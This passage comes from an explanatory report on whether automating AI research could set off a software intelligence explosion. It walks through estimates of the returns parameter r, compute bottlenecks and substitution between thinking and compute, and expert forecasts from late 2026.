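is above 1. In the example, random search gives an r of 0.5, so progress slows down. The search with an exponent of 0.33 gives an r of 1.5, so it speeds up. A one-time improvement in the constant makes every step faster but doesn't change r.

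*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, illustrates how progress can either fizzle out or accelerate as ideas get harder to find. In its example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two systems. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5 and the third about 1.1, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. Physical limits would slow progress before then, though nobody knows how far away they are.

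With λ at 1, the value of r determines how the doublings change:

| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 0.82 times |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times |

Progress can be fast at first even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and r is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

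### Estimates of r

If λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Forethought collected estimates of r for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
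| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the evidence is thin. For image recognition, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is the typical algorithm's 28% annual improvement divided by the 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which is a very rough measure of research.

Forethought then makes two upward adjustments, each possibly as large as a factor of two. One is for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as better prompting and faster generation. The other is for new abilities that efficiency measurements miss. With these adjustments, its best guess for r is 1 to 4. Forethought lowers this range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. All these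 adjustments rest more on judgment than on measurement, and the final range includes both progress that speeds up and progress that slows down.

The rate of software progress is uncertain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* combines the speedrun with data on older training runs and estimates that algorithms for small models became about 1.6 times as efficient each year, or 2.2 times if better use of data is included. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the figure at 2.8. Forethought assumes a doubling every six months, or a factor of four a year. For the same growth in research, the fastest of these rates gives an r about three times as high as the slowest.

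The amount of research is even harder to measure, as the speedrun shows. Contestants had spent roughly 330 hours on it by January 2025 and 1,650 hours by April 2026. Total effort therefore doubled 2.3 times while training speed doubled 1.2 times, giving an r of about 0.5. But the contestants also relied on earlier research. If the total should include 10,000 hours of that work, effort rose by only 13%, and r is about 7. Nobody knows how many hours to include, so the same records could point to either slowing or accelerating progress.

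The speedrun also tests only a small part of AI research. Jordan and colleagues expect that some of its techniques won't work in larger models, and gains that grow with scale can't show up in a contest that fixes the model's size.

### Does intelligence get steeply harder to improve?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, used human evolution as evidence about how much a mind would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the difference in what the two species can achieve is much greater. Evolution produced that difference in a few million years, with no sign that each further improvement took vastly longer than the last. Yudkowsky argued that this would be surprising if intelligence became steeply harder to improve.

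This evidence is weaker for software than for intelligence in general, because a larger brain is more like extra hardware than a better algorithm. It is also subject to the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described.

The opposite hypothesis is that each generation of AI will find it harder to build the next, despite being more capable. An early system might need one month to design its successor, while a later one might need six. In the growth model, this means β is larger than λ.

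Supporting this hypothesis requires evidence that problems get harder faster than researchers become more capable. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero. For chips, productivity fell 18-fold, but density doubled about 21 times while research doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. Computer chess, with an estimated r of 0.8, may be an example of the required evidence, but it is only one field and the estimate is uncertain.

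Researchers also have no agreed way to measure a doubling of intelligence. Forethought counts an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as running twice as many copies would. That works for modest improvements, but it is unclear how to score a discovery that no number of the old systems could have made.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

A common objection to the model is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have argued that the two grew together in the past, so the historical record can't show what would happen if AI increased the amount of thinking while computing power stayed fixed. Each new scale of computing may also have given researchers a new set of easy improvements, which would run out without more hardware.

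Economists usually describe such cases with a formula for how well one input can replace another. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the amount of thinking, both equal to 1 at the start:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A higher ρ means that thinking is a better substitute for computing. The table shows what happens if AI increases L while K stays the same. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes R = √(K × L).

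| ρ | Research output with 100 times as much thinking | Most that unlimited thinking could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 30 times | No limit |

If ρ is −1, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the pace. If ρ is 0, the pace has no limit, but the fixed computing power halves r, the same reduction as Forethought's. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well thinking can substitute for computing from data on leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two versions of the model. Thinking was a good substitute in one version but hardly a substitute in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

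The disagreement is largely about which experiments matter. If researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed capability, doubling software efficiency halves the computing each experiment takes, so the same hardware can run twice as many. If they have to test each idea on the largest model they can train, better software makes each test model more capable but doesn't let them run more tests.

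Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. They could fix errors before running experiments, stop experiments once the answer is clear, and work on methods such as prompting that don't require large training runs. They could also extrapolate from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But small tests can miss designs that improve only at large scale.

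The speedrun offers some evidence on both sides. The two contributors interviewed each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. AI agents have relied much more on trial and error. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents working only on the optimizer and related settings used about 14,000 GPU-hours and 10,000 runs. Their best result cut training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. Human ideas seem to have replaced a lot of computing in the speedrun, but a full run takes minutes. Training a leading model takes months, and ideas that fail only at that scale are much more expensive to rule out.

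The length of training is a separate obstacle, since each generation of AI has to be trained before it can design the next. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, they could use a 30-fold gain to train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. The need to shorten training would delay an intelligence explosion more than prevent it, as long as efficiency keeps improving.

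### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main finding, as reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

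A faster pace doesn't by itself show that r is above 1. If λ is 0.5 and AI quickly quadruples the amount of research, progress doubles in speed whatever β is. β matters later, when the easier improvements are gone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against a steep rise in difficulty, although such a rise might not be visible yet. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Under the growth model, the acceleration would compound only if r stayed above 1.

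The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cites AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. AI systems went from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. They did this partly by persistently combining known ideas, and Patel thinks much of AI research progresses the same way.

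The comparison supports the claim that AI can make rare finds when it can check its own work. It is weaker evidence of how the cost of those finds will grow in AI research, because checking a proof costs far less than training a large model. Cindy Wu also objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has useful measures, such as how well a model predicts new text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

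Patel also describes a study, done with the Princeton student Jerry Han, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering it and generating synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so Patel thinks AI could automate it. Progress in AI could therefore continue even if rare architectures became very expensive to find.

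Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years at 10% to 20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an explosion above 50%. Erdil said they differed mainly on how likely better AI was to keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude, with a fixed amount of computing power, before progress fizzled out.
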